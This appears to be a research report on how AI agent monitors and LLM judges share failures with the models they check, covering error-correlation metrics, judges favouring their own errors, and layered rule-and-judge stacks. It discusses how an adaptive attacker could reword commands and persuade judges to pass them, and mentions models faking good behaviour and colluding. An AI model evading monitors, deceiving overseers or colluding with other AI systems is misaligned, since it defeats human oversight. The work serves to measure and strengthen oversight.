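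The handoff succeeded only if both agents did, so dependence helped by making their failures fall on the same tasks. When both agents used the same model, both succeeded on 59.7% of tasks, compared with the 38.1% that independence predicts. Dependence harms a monitored system, because a monitor is useful only when the actor has failed, and shared failures make the monitor more likely to fail in those cases too.

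Several features of the experiment limit how far its results generalize. The agents used mid-sized models at a setting that gives little random variation, which makes two copies more likely to produce the same answer. The replacement models also differed from the original in ability, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of having different weaknesses from the effect of having more or fewer of them. Bhardwaj's company develops the software that the wider study evaluates, although the team recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported that the one about vendors failed.

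### Measuring agreement on mistakes

Testers often want to know whether two models make similar mistakes before they build a monitor from one of them. Simply counting how often the models agree is misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore propose a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

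κ<sub>p</sub> = (c<sub>obs</sub> − c<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − c<sub>exp</sub>)

Here c<sub>obs</sub> is the observed agreement between the two models on a set of multiple-choice questions. For each question, testers multiply the probabilities that the two models give each option, then add the products. The sum is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. Averaging these sums over all the questions gives c<sub>obs</sub>.

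The expected agreement, c<sub>exp</sub>, is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and every question has m options, then:

c<sub>exp</sub> = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

The first term covers agreement on the correct option. The second covers agreement on a wrong one, assuming each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

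If two models each give the correct option an average probability of 80% on four-option questions, their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If their observed agreement is 0.75, κ<sub>p</sub> is about 0.28, where 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance and 1 means complete agreement.

CAPA improves on an earlier measure, error consistency, which counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they choose different wrong answers. Monitors that can only allow or reject an action can't choose different wrong answers, so CAPA gives the same result as error consistency if testers use their verdicts without probabilities. If the two error rates are also equal, both measures equal φ.

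Like φ, the measure has a maximum that falls as the two error rates move apart. If one model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and the other on 50%, the measure can't exceed 0.2, even if the weaker model misses every question the stronger one misses. A low value between a strong actor and a weak monitor is therefore not good evidence that the monitor would catch the actor's errors.

### Judges that favour similar models

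Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether language models give higher marks to models like themselves. They asked each of 39 models to answer 8,707 difficult questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

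Judges marked more answers as correct when the model giving them was more similar to the judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because more accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations for the nine judges ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's free-text answers as correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. If the small Qwen model did no better in free text, at least 30% of its answers were wrong but marked correct, which is more than half of its errors.

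The correlations don't give a value of ρ, because a judge can raise a similar model's mark by accepting more of its wrong answers or by rejecting fewer of its right ones, and only accepting a wrong answer is a miss. The experiment also didn't vary the models' similarity while holding everything else fixed, so Goel and colleagues don't claim that similarity causes the higher marks.

They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Average similarity, measured by κ<sub>p</sub>, rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and it wasn't clearly absent in models with an unusual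 architecture.

If the trend has continued, a team that upgrades both its actor and its monitor could reduce the errors of each while increasing the proportion of errors they share. But the data come from multiple-choice tests of models available by early 2025, so they are only indirect evidence about current agents and their tool calls.

### Checking their own answers and those of others

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues compared three kinds of checker for a model's answers: the model itself, another model from the same family, and a model from a different family. They used 37 models and nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions.

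They measured the benefit as verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 95% of its correct answers and half of its wrong ones. About 74% of the accepted answers are then correct, a gain of about 14 percentage points. If the checker accepts only a fifth of the wrong answers, the gain rises to about 28 points.

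Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from another family check them. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Among pairs of different models, the checker accepted more wrong answers when the two tended to write similar solutions.

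There is another possible explanation for the result of this comparison. A strong model makes most of its mistakes on hard problems, whereas weaker models from other families also make obvious ones. The strong model could therefore be worse at catching its own errors just because they are harder to catch, and another equally strong checker might miss them too.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations. They collected six models' wrong answers to questions about medical images and asked all six models to judge every answer. Each judgement was made in a new conversation that didn't reveal which model had written the answer. Their statistical analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the checkers were and in how hard each model's errors were to catch.

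All six models still favoured their own errors. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had written the answer itself. This is stronger evidence of dependence than the higher marks in Goel and colleagues' experiment, because it is based only on wrong answers and every model checked the same ones.

How much a given odds ratio raises ρ depends on how often the monitor misses other models' errors. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average, which leaves little room for ρ to rise. If a monitor misses 60% of other models' errors, the smallest odds ratio raises its miss rate on its own errors to 78% and the largest raises it to 93%, so ρ is between about 1.3 and 1.5. If the same odds ratios applied to a monitor that misses only 5% of other models' errors, it would miss between 11% and 31% of its own, and ρ would be between about 2.2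 and 6.2.

The six models were small and did considerably worse on medical images than on general ones, so their 71% miss rate is a poor guide to how stronger monitors would perform. But the preference for their own errors appeared in every model tested.

### Why hiding the answer is not enough

A monitor might approve a wrong answer because seeing the answer makes it look plausible. Jin and colleagues tested this by asking the models to solve the problem again without seeing their earlier answer. In 79.0% of the cases where the earlier answer was wrong, the new answer matched the earlier one or was compatible with it. Hiding the first answer prevents the monitor from copying it, but the monitor may still make the same mistake for the same reason.

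A narrower check worked better. When a model's two answers disagreed, Jin and colleagues had it identify the smallest visible difference that would decide between them. The model then examined the image for that feature without being told either answer, and a fixed rule turned its observation into a verdict. This reversed 23.9% of the wrong acceptances but also 12.1% of the correct ones.

Checks by the same model can be useful if they add something the original attempt lacked. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several possible ways they can do this. Comparing several attempts can reveal a disagreement that needs investigating, and a checker can focus on one claim instead of the whole task, look up a source, or repeat a calculation. None of this helps if every attempt makes the same mistake and nobody thinks to check it.

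The usefulness of self-checking also varies between models and tasks. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested it as a way for models to decide which of their answers to trust. On a set of science questions, one Qwen model had an error rate of 27.1% on the 80% of its answers that it rated most reliable, and 12.1% on the top half. For Phi-2, tested on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the error rate fell only from 49.4% to 43.0% between the same two groups. A model can thus detect some of its own errors and still be worse at catching them than a different model would be.

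Lu and colleagues also found that checking helped more with mathematical and logical problems than with factual questions. A completed Sudoku is easy to check against the rules, however hard it was to solve, but checking a fact usually requires the same knowledge as supplying it. For an AI agent, checking a spending limit is like checking a Sudoku, while judging whether a file is still needed may be more like checking a fact.

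### What training leaves for the monitor

Better training can make an actor safer while making its monitor less useful. If training mostly removes errors on easy demands, the remaining errors will be concentrated on hard ones, where the monitor is also weak.

The earlier example with ordinary and hard demands shows how large this effect can be. The monitor misses 2% of errors on ordinary demands and 50% on hard ones, and hard demands make up 5% of the total. Suppose training cuts the actor's error rate on ordinary demands by nine-tenths and doesn't change anything else:

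| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Actor errs on ordinary demands | 1% | 0.1% |
| Actor errs on hard demands | 40% | 40% |
| Actor errs overall | 2.95% | 2.10% |
| Monitor misses, as a share of the actor's errors | 35% | 48% |
| Undetected errors, as a share of all demands | 1.02% | 1.00% |
| ρ | 7.9 | 10.9 |

The actor makes 29% fewer errors, but undetected errors fall by less than 2%. An engineer who multiplied the new error rate by the old miss rate of 35% would expect undetected errors on only 0.72% of demands.

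*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) provides two quantities that show this. Safety gain compares the monitored system with the same system without its monitor, while residual hazard compares it with an ideal system. If every detected error is harmless, the monitor in the example prevents errors on 1.93% of demands before training and 1.09% afterwards. Its safety gain falls by more than two-fifths, although the monitor is the same and the residual hazard hardly changes.

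Training can also reduce dependence. If it had instead halved the errors on hard demands, the monitor's miss rate on the actor's errors would have fallen to about 27%, and undetected errors would have roughly halved. The effect depends on which errors training removes, so a lower overall error rate for the actor doesn't show whether ρ rose or fell.

Lu and colleagues found that the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which had extensive training in reasoning, gained almost nothing from a separate check of their own answers. These models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, respectively. Older Llama and Qwen models used such phrases in only 1% to 2% of solutions and gained more from the separate check. Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer models had already corrected the errors that a second look would have found. This pattern is consistent with training removing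 the errors that a model can catch for itself, but comparing a few model families can't rule out other explanations.

After this training, models in two Qwen families solved more problems and became better at checking other families' answers. But they also accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves, so the training made them more useful for monitoring other families' models and less useful for monitoring themselves.

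### Using the monitor to train the actor

The problem is worse if developers train the actor to get the monitor's approval. The monitor approves both correct actions and the errors it misses, so rewarding approval encourages both.

Suppose an actor errs on 10% of demands. Half of its errors are obvious and half are subtle, and the monitor misses 2% of the obvious ones and 50% of the subtle ones. Overall, it misses 26% of the actor's errors, leaving undetected errors on 2.6% of demands. Developers then keep only the actions that the monitor approves and train the actor to imitate them. If the monitor approves every correct action and the actor learns to reproduce the approved mix exactly, the actor's error rate falls to 2.8%. But subtle errors now outnumber obvious ones by 25 to 1, so the monitor misses 48% of the actor's errors.

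Training still reduced undetected errors from 2.6% to about 1.4% of demands, but developers who assumed the monitor's miss rate was unchanged would expect 0.7%. A monitor can therefore be useful as a training signal but afterwards provide less protection than its earlier test results suggest.

This calculation assumes that the actor only changes how often it makes its existing kinds of error. But an actor that tries new behaviour during training, and is rewarded for whatever the monitor approves, could also learn new errors that the monitor misses. If these errors are easier to produce than correct actions, undetected errors could become more common than before training.

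Learning from a model's judgements can also pass on its mistakes. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on smaller models' answers and compared them with the same larger models trained on correct answers. On questions that the smaller model got wrong and the version trained on correct answers got right, the version trained on the smaller model's answers was wrong 28.1% of the time. It was right on 42.2% of the questions that the smaller model got right and the other version got wrong. Both changes would make the smaller model less useful as a later monitor, because it would share more of the larger model's errors and there would be fewer errors it could catch. Goel and colleagues didn't test the smaller models in that role.

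Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that monitoring techniques be as unrelated as possible to those used in training, because the monitor's main purpose is to catch what training failed to remove. It generally accepts using the same techniques for monitoring and for tests before release. Developers could still weaken a monitor by repeatedly choosing designs that do well on it, but DeepMind expects this effect to be minor in practice and outweighed by the safety benefits.

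DeepMind also proposes investigating failures that monitors find in use and feeding the lessons back into training. This should make the actor safer, but on its own it concentrates on errors that the monitor can already detect. Also investigating a random sample of approved actions could help developers find and correct some of the errors that the monitor misses.

### Human reviewers who read the machine's reasoning

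Ghanem notes that human reviewers can lose their independence from an actor by reading the machine's verdict first, even if neither the reviewers nor the actor has changed. Reading the actor's reasoning could have the same effect, since a plausible explanation may lead a reviewer to skip a check that would have found the actor's mistake.

Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 5% of unsafe actions. If the reviewer instead accepts the actor's explanation without further checks in 20% of the cases where it is wrong, and checks the rest as carefully as before, the miss rate is:

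0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24

The reviewer now misses 24% of the actor's errors, which is 4.8 times its miss rate when working alone (ρ = 4.8). Improving the reviewer on the remaining checks can't bring the miss rate below 20%.

The experimental evidence Ghanem cites is indirect. In one controlled study, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. This suggests that people don't reliably compensate for a machine's errors, but the participants were writing code with the assistant, not reviewing its finished work. The study therefore can't show how much reading an actor's reasoning would increase a reviewer's miss rate.

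Testers could measure how the actor's reasoning affects reviewers by randomly assigning them to see the action and its evidence with or without that reasoning. Both groups would judge the same unsafe actions, so a difference in their miss rates would show that effect. Both groups should also judge safe actions, because a good explanation may prevent false alarms.

Reviewers could keep some of both benefits by recording one verdict before they read the actor's reasoning and another afterwards. If they often switch from rejecting to allowing actions that turn out to be unsafe, the explanations are misleading them. In Jin and colleagues' narrower check, the model similarly records what it sees in the image before it learns which answers the observation will decide between. Their other results suggest that a separate first verdict may still repeat the actor's mistake, particularly if the reviewer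 relies on the same evidence.

### When to measure again

ρ describes one pair on one mix of demands, so it can become out of date if either member of the pair or the mix changes. Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise say that upgrading a model invalidates their reliability guarantees, but they don't know how quickly a guarantee loses its value when conditions change gradually.

Not every change requires testers to start from the beginning:

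| What has changed | What testers can reuse | What they need to do |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's model, prompt or inputs | The actor's labelled errors and the seeded cases | Run the new monitor on both sets |
| The actor's model, prompt or tools | The monitor's results on the seeded cases | Collect and label the new actor's errors |
| The mix of demands | Miss rates for each class of error, if the errors within each class are still similar | Estimate how common each class now is |
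| A data source that both rely on | Only the cases that the change doesn't affect | Test both again with the new source |

If developers used the monitor to train the actor, someone or something other than the monitor has to label the new errors. The labeller also shouldn't run on the monitor's model, because the count would leave out errors that both overlook.

Human reviewers need to be retested when the information they see changes, even if the software hasn't changed. For example, adding a summary of the actor's reasoning to the approval screen would require retesting.

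As the actor improves, testers must run more tasks for each new measurement. They can expect to collect 200 of the actor's errors from 5,000 tasks if its error rate is 4%, but they need 20,000 tasks if the rate is 1%. Reusing errors from the previous version would save time, but it would probably make the monitor look better than it is, because those errors include ones that training has since removed.

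Teams that rent models from a vendor may not know when to repeat the test, because a model's version can change without an obvious sign, as it did in Yang's tests. An operator who relies on a measured ρ should therefore log which model version produced each action and verdict, and stop using that value when the version of either model changes.

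## How much protection additional layers give

Designers often respond to a monitor's misses by adding another monitor. The added protection depends on the share of those misses the new one catches, which can differ greatly from the share of unsafe actions it catches when tested alone. Yang measured this difference for two common kinds of monitor for AI agents: fixed text rules and language-model judges.

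### Rules and judges on the same actions

Of Yang's 1,119 labelled agent actions, a monitor should block 560 and allow 379. The other 180 call only for a warning, so they don't count towards either error rate. The rule layer has 174 rules, each of which looks for a pattern in the text of the proposed action. Three of the four judges were Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), and the fourth was recorded as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

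Each layer could allow an action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a person. A warning on an unsafe action counts as a miss because the action still goes ahead. Except where noted, the figures below also count a referral as a miss.

The rules alone missed 13.9% of the unsafe actions, and each judge alone missed between 9.8% and 19.1%. For each pair, the table shows how many unsafe actions both missed and how many they would be expected to miss if their misses were independent. The last column gives the pair's value in multiplication-equivalent layers (n), where 2 means independence.

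| Pair | Expected joint misses | Observed joint misses | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 7.7 | 10 | 1.88 |
| Rules and Haiku | 10.6 | 14 | 1.86 |
| Rules and Opus | 8.5 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 14.9 | 14 | 2.03 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 7.5 | 31 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6.0 | 27 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 10.5 | 32 | 1.44 |
| Haiku and Opus | 8.3 | 35 | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 14.5 | 52 | 1.30 |
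| Opus and Sonnet | 11.7 | 53 | 1.22 |

Pairs of judges both missed the same action three to four and a half times as often as they would have if their misses were independent. For pairs that included the rules, the rate of shared misses was close to what independence would give. Unequal miss rates don't explain this difference, because the lowest possible n was between 1.01 and 1.17 for every pair.

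Adding judges reduced the number of missed actions slowly. The three Claude judges together missed 32 actions, and adding GPT-5.5 reduced this to 19, for an n of 1.65. The text-pattern rules combined with any single judge missed only 7 to 14, fewer than all four judges together.

The contrast is clear only when the three separate collections of actions are combined. Within each collection, the pairs with rules still had higher values of n, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The study also detected no dependence between the rules and judges, but Yang's equivalence test failed, so they may still be somewhat dependent.

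Counting referrals as catches would overstate the performance of GPT-5.5, which referred 47 unsafe actions, far more than any other layer. GPT-5.5 would become the most accurate judge and the one least correlated with the others. It would also appear to add 21 catches to those made by the three Claude judges, although 8 of the 21 were referrals. These are among the five conclusions that changed with the scoring rule. The contrast between rules and judges remained, with an n of 1.80 to 2.13 for pairs with rules and 1.21 to 1.57 for pairs of judges.

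An older model version that had not been requested also answered 50 of the Opus judge's 112 batches. It judged 79% of the unsafe actions in one collection but only 32% in another, so differences between collections in Opus's results may reflect the change of model. Yang later repeated the tests with fixed versions of all three Claude judges and found the same contrast, with an n of 1.88 to 2.18 for pairs with rules and 1.20 to 1.37 for pairs of judges.

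The judges' separate error rates were much less stable. In the repeat, an older version of Sonnet missed 31 unsafe actions, while the newer version missed 107 in the main test. But the older version also raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 safe actions, compared with 4 for the newer one, so it was mostly just stricter.

### Judges from different vendors

GPT-5.5 seemed slightly less dependent on the Claude judges than they were on one another, with an n of 1.34 to 1.44 compared with 1.22 to 1.32. However, its verdicts came from an older test that used larger batches and did not record the model version. Yang therefore tested a judge from a third vendor, DeepSeek, on 431 of the unsafe actions and recorded the version for every call. Its n was 1.26 to 1.34 when paired with the other judges, about the same as for two Claude judges, and 1.83 when paired with the rules. As in the handoff experiment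 by Bhardwaj and colleagues, changing the vendor gave no clear advantage.

Vendors' models also make similar mistakes on general knowledge tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 349 models on Hugging Face's public leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's, Helm. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% on Helm. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

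On Helm, this agreement was only 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company, after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the company effect was slightly larger, at about 7 points compared with 5 for accuracy.

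Models from different vendors can also be very similar. When a Google model and one from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

These figures don't give a value of ρ, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong and don't include how often that happens. They are most relevant to a monitor that solves the task itself and approves the actor's answer if the two match. Suppose such a monitor also fails on half of the tasks the actor gets wrong. If its wrong answers match the actor's 60% of the time, it approves 30% of the actor's errors. If it chose among three wrong answers at random, it would approve about 17%. Kim and colleagues tested judges that worked this way and found that they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially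 those from the same company.

Every model may be prone to some of the same wrong answers, and the measure doesn't distinguish this from a weakness that two particular models share. Yang tried to separate the two explanations for the judges by scoring each action's difficulty by how many other layers missed it. When the score used only the other two judges, difficulty accounted for 54% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how referrals were counted. Including the rule layer lowered this to between 32% and 48%. The rules' misses are a poor guide to which actions judges find hard, but two judges are also too few to measure difficulty reliably. The data therefore don't show how much of the dependence more varied judges could remove.

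Larger panels run into the same problem. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ̄, into an equivalent number of independent votes for a panel of k judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. Judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different families.

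Kohli's number is for a majority vote and Yang's n is for a stack where one objection stops an action, so the two aren't comparable. The more relevant result for such a stack is that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these questions were ambiguous enough that people also disagreed about them, so all the judges may be wrong together less often on tasks with clearer answers.

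### Solo accuracy and added protection

The reduction in misses from adding a layer is:

P(existing stack misses) × P(new layer catches, given that the existing stack misses)

Solo accuracy measures how often the new layer catches unsafe actions overall, and the existing stack would have caught most of those anyway. Using solo accuracy in place of the second term repeats the mistake in the multiplication argument.

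Yang tested several additions to each of the four stacks that contain three of the four judges. Those stacks had 98 misses in total, counting an action once for each stack that missed it.

| Layer added | Share of all unsafe actions it catches alone | Share of the stacks' 98 misses it catches |
|---|---|---|
| The rule layer | 86% | 88% |
| The rule layer with extra cloud rules | 89% | 88% |
| The remaining judge (average) | 87% | 22% |
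| A simple blocklist of 50 patterns | 14% | 9% |

The rules and the fourth judge look equally good when tested alone, but the rules catch four times as many of the actions that the other three judges miss. The rules do about as well on those actions as on any others, while the fourth judge does much worse on them because it tends to miss the same actions as the other three.

The extra cloud rules show that a layer can improve without adding protection to the full stack. They reduced the rule layer's misses from 78 to 62, and the improvement was genuine because their developer wrote them without consulting the test actions. But all the three-judge stacks already caught every action the new rules added, so the rules would have helped a team that relied on rules alone but not one that also used these judges.

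The cloud rules also made the rule layer look more dependent on the judges. In the collection where they had most of their effect, the n for the rules and GPT-5.5 fell from 1.96 to 1.71, although the pair missed the same seven actions as before. The rule layer now missed fewer actions, so those seven made up a larger share of its misses. A team that compared only n would think it had lost protection, even though the number of joint misses had not changed.

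This result rests on one set of rules and fewer than 20 newly caught actions, so other rules might well catch something new. Even the weak blocklist caught two or three actions that each three-judge stack missed. Yang's results show that solo accuracy can be a misleading guide to added protection, but four candidates are too few to yield a formula for predicting it. Yang expects a weak judge to add almost nothing to a stack of better judges, but had no suitable judge to test this with.

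Additional layers can also increase false alarms. If any layer can stop an action, fewer safe actions are stopped when the layers' false alarms fall on the same ones. On 246 safe actions, the rules and the DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms, 6 of them on the same actions, so together they would have stopped 28. The rules had at most one false alarm in common with each of the other judges. An ideal new layer would therefore miss unsafe actions independently of the other layers but raise its false alarms on the same safe actions as they do.

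### Independence without competence

The rule layer did well partly because its developers had tuned it on similar actions. On the collection they used for tuning, one of three, it missed 6.2% of unsafe actions if referrals count as catches. On another, it missed 6.1% after the developers added rules for cases that exposed gaps. The third collection covered areas that the standard rules did not target, such as cloud identity, databases and software supply chains. The layer missed 46 of 87 unsafe actions there, or 52.9%.

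A layer this weak protects little even if its misses are independent. Suppose a judge misses 10% of unsafe actions. Adding an independent layer that misses 6% would leave 0.6% of unsafe actions undetected, but adding one that misses 53% would leave 5.3%. A second judge that misses half of the actions the first one misses would leave 5%. On unfamiliar actions, the independent rules would protect slightly less than this second judge, even though its misses depend on the first judge's.

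Yang had to withdraw a broader claim for this reason. In the collection that developers had added rules for, combining the rules with a judge did significantly better than combining two judges in all 12 comparisons. In the unfamiliar collection, the combination with rules had the advantage in only one of the 12, and nine reversed. Fixed rules are therefore a good addition when they cover the actions an agent will take, which testers can check only on actions that the rules' developers haven't seen.

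The contrast also weakened on another team's test set of 598 samples of risky code. Of the 558 that all three Claude judges assessed, the rules missed 77% and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. On Yang's rescaled measure, where 0 means complete dependence and 1 means independence, pairs that included the rules scored 0.43 to 0.49, down from at least 0.86 on the main set. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules' near-independence on the main set may therefore not carry over to harder or less familiar actions.

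None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the monitors. Someone who knows the rules can reword a command until no pattern matches, then add text that persuades the judge to allow it. Because such an attacker searches for the few actions that both layers miss, attacks can succeed more often than those actions appear in a fixed collection. In experiments on safeguards against prompts that provoke harmful answers, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) likewise found that a safeguard's strength and its similarity to other safeguards both depend on the attack.

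### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

Developers also use several layers of protection when they train a model to behave safely. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether the main techniques would fail under the same conditions.

Nobody can collect a large sample of catastrophic failures to see which techniques fail together, so Dung and Mai compare them by argument. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of not providing safety. They then ask whether each of seven failure modes applies to each of seven techniques:

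- Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs.
- AI feedback uses ratings from another model that follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on labels from a weaker supervisor.
- Debate rewards models for winning an argument before a human judge.
- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks among weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the combined results.
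- Representation engineering finds and alters the internal patterns associated with traits such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

This is how they classify the techniques in their summary:

| Failure mode | Techniques prone to it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
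| Capabilities become extreme or rise suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| The model learns early to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
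| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Safety training generalises in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

Dung and Mai divide the techniques into three groups. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation need few extra resources and fit current training methods, but they share almost all their failure modes. Iterated amplification and Scientist AI avoid most of those failure modes but need far more resources. Debate and representation engineering fall between these groups in the resources they need. They also complement each other, because debate could expose a model that is faking good behaviour, and representation engineering avoids most of debate's weaknesses. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining the two, although both would still be vulnerable to dangerous generalisation,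 according to their table.

Some of the classifications have better support than others. Researchers have shown that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, even if the model was already trained on human feedback. This is direct evidence that human feedback doesn't prevent the problem. Dung and Mai extend the conclusion to AI feedback because the two methods train a model in similar ways. That extension is plausible but untested.

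Their table and discussion also disagree in places. In the table, they list iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the discussion they say it may be prone to both. Counting those two would give it four failure modes instead of two, which would undermine their claim that it is among the techniques with the fewest. They also give conflicting accounts of whether representation engineering is prone to dangerous generalisation.

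Even a fully consistent table couldn't show how strongly the techniques' failures are correlated. It gives every failure mode the same weight, whatever its probability, and doesn't distinguish a technique that would certainly fail from one that might. Two techniques that share four unlikely failure modes could be safer together than two that share a single likely mode. The number of shared modes also depends on how finely the modes are divided, much as the structural cut depends on which faults designers list.

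The comparison does identify conditions that could defeat many layers at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model learns early to fake good behaviour, and that this would defeat every technique its developers use. The chance of failure is then at least 5%, however many of those techniques they add. Testing the model on more tasks might not reveal the problem, because a deceptive model could behave well on all of them.

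Dung and Mai deliberately leave monitoring out of the comparison, but regard it as a promising additional layer because it works so differently from training. They call their analysis exploratory and want experiments to check it. Debate and representation engineering would be a natural pair to test first, although Dung and Mai know of no state-of-the-art model trained through debate.

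## Monitors simple enough to be possibly perfect

The protection from an extra layer is hard to predict because fallible components tend to fail on the same cases. Designers can avoid this problem if one component is so simple that it may have no faults. Assessors then estimate the probability that it is faultless, instead of how often its failures coincide with the other component's.

The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. Its target was to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less. Engineers might reasonably claim that it has no design faults, but a regulator would want to know how likely that claim is to be true. In *Reasoning About The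 Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) showed how to combine that probability with the failure rate of the complex system.

A channel is "perfect" if it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. Perfection differs from correctness, which engineers judge against detailed requirements that may themselves be wrong. A channel is "possibly perfect" if it could be perfect but nobody can be certain, so assessors describe it by the probability that it is imperfect.

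### Why multiplication is valid here

Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one, and suppose that either can make the system safe. Let p<sub>A</sub> be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p<sub>B</sub> the probability that B is imperfect. There are four possibilities on any demand:

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A works | The system is safe | The system is safe |
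| A fails | B makes the system safe | The system may fail |

The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect:

P(system fails) = P(A fails and B is imperfect) × P(B also fails, given that A fails and B is imperfect)

An imperfect B might fail on only a few demands, but Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. The last term is then 1, which leaves an upper limit:

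P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

B either has a fault or doesn't before the demand arrives. If p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> are known, a demand that defeats A doesn't change the probability that B has a fault somewhere. The two events are therefore independent:

P(system fails) ≤ p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>

If A fails on 1 demand in 10,000 (p<sub>A</sub> = 0.0001) and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect (p<sub>B</sub> = 0.01), the system fails on at most one demand in a million.

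The same reasoning wouldn't work for two fallible channels, because of the shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. The worst-case assumption allows for the strongest possible dependence of this kind, so assessors don't need to estimate ρ.

A 1% chance of imperfection is a much stronger claim than a 1% failure rate. If B failed on 1% of demands, those could include every demand on which A fails. The system would then fail as often as A alone, on 1 demand in 10,000.

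The one-in-a-million limit is an average over the versions of B that its developers might have built. Suppose 99 of 100 possible versions are perfect and one is useless. A system with a perfect version never fails, while the system with the useless one fails on 1 demand in 10,000. An operator has only one system and doesn't know which kind it is. The average is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to accept the design, but it doesn't predict how often a particular system will fail.

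### Evidence that a channel is perfect

Testers can estimate p<sub>A</sub> by running A on demands drawn from the operational profile. Littlewood and Rushby consider this feasible for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000. For p<sub>B</sub>, assessors need reasons to believe that B has no critical faults. The best evidence is a simple design, a formal specification that accurately captures the safety requirements, a machine-checked proof that the software meets that specification, and a record of failure-free tests.

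Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values of p<sub>B</sub> between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible. But they acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities, so these values are much less secure than a failure rate measured in tests.

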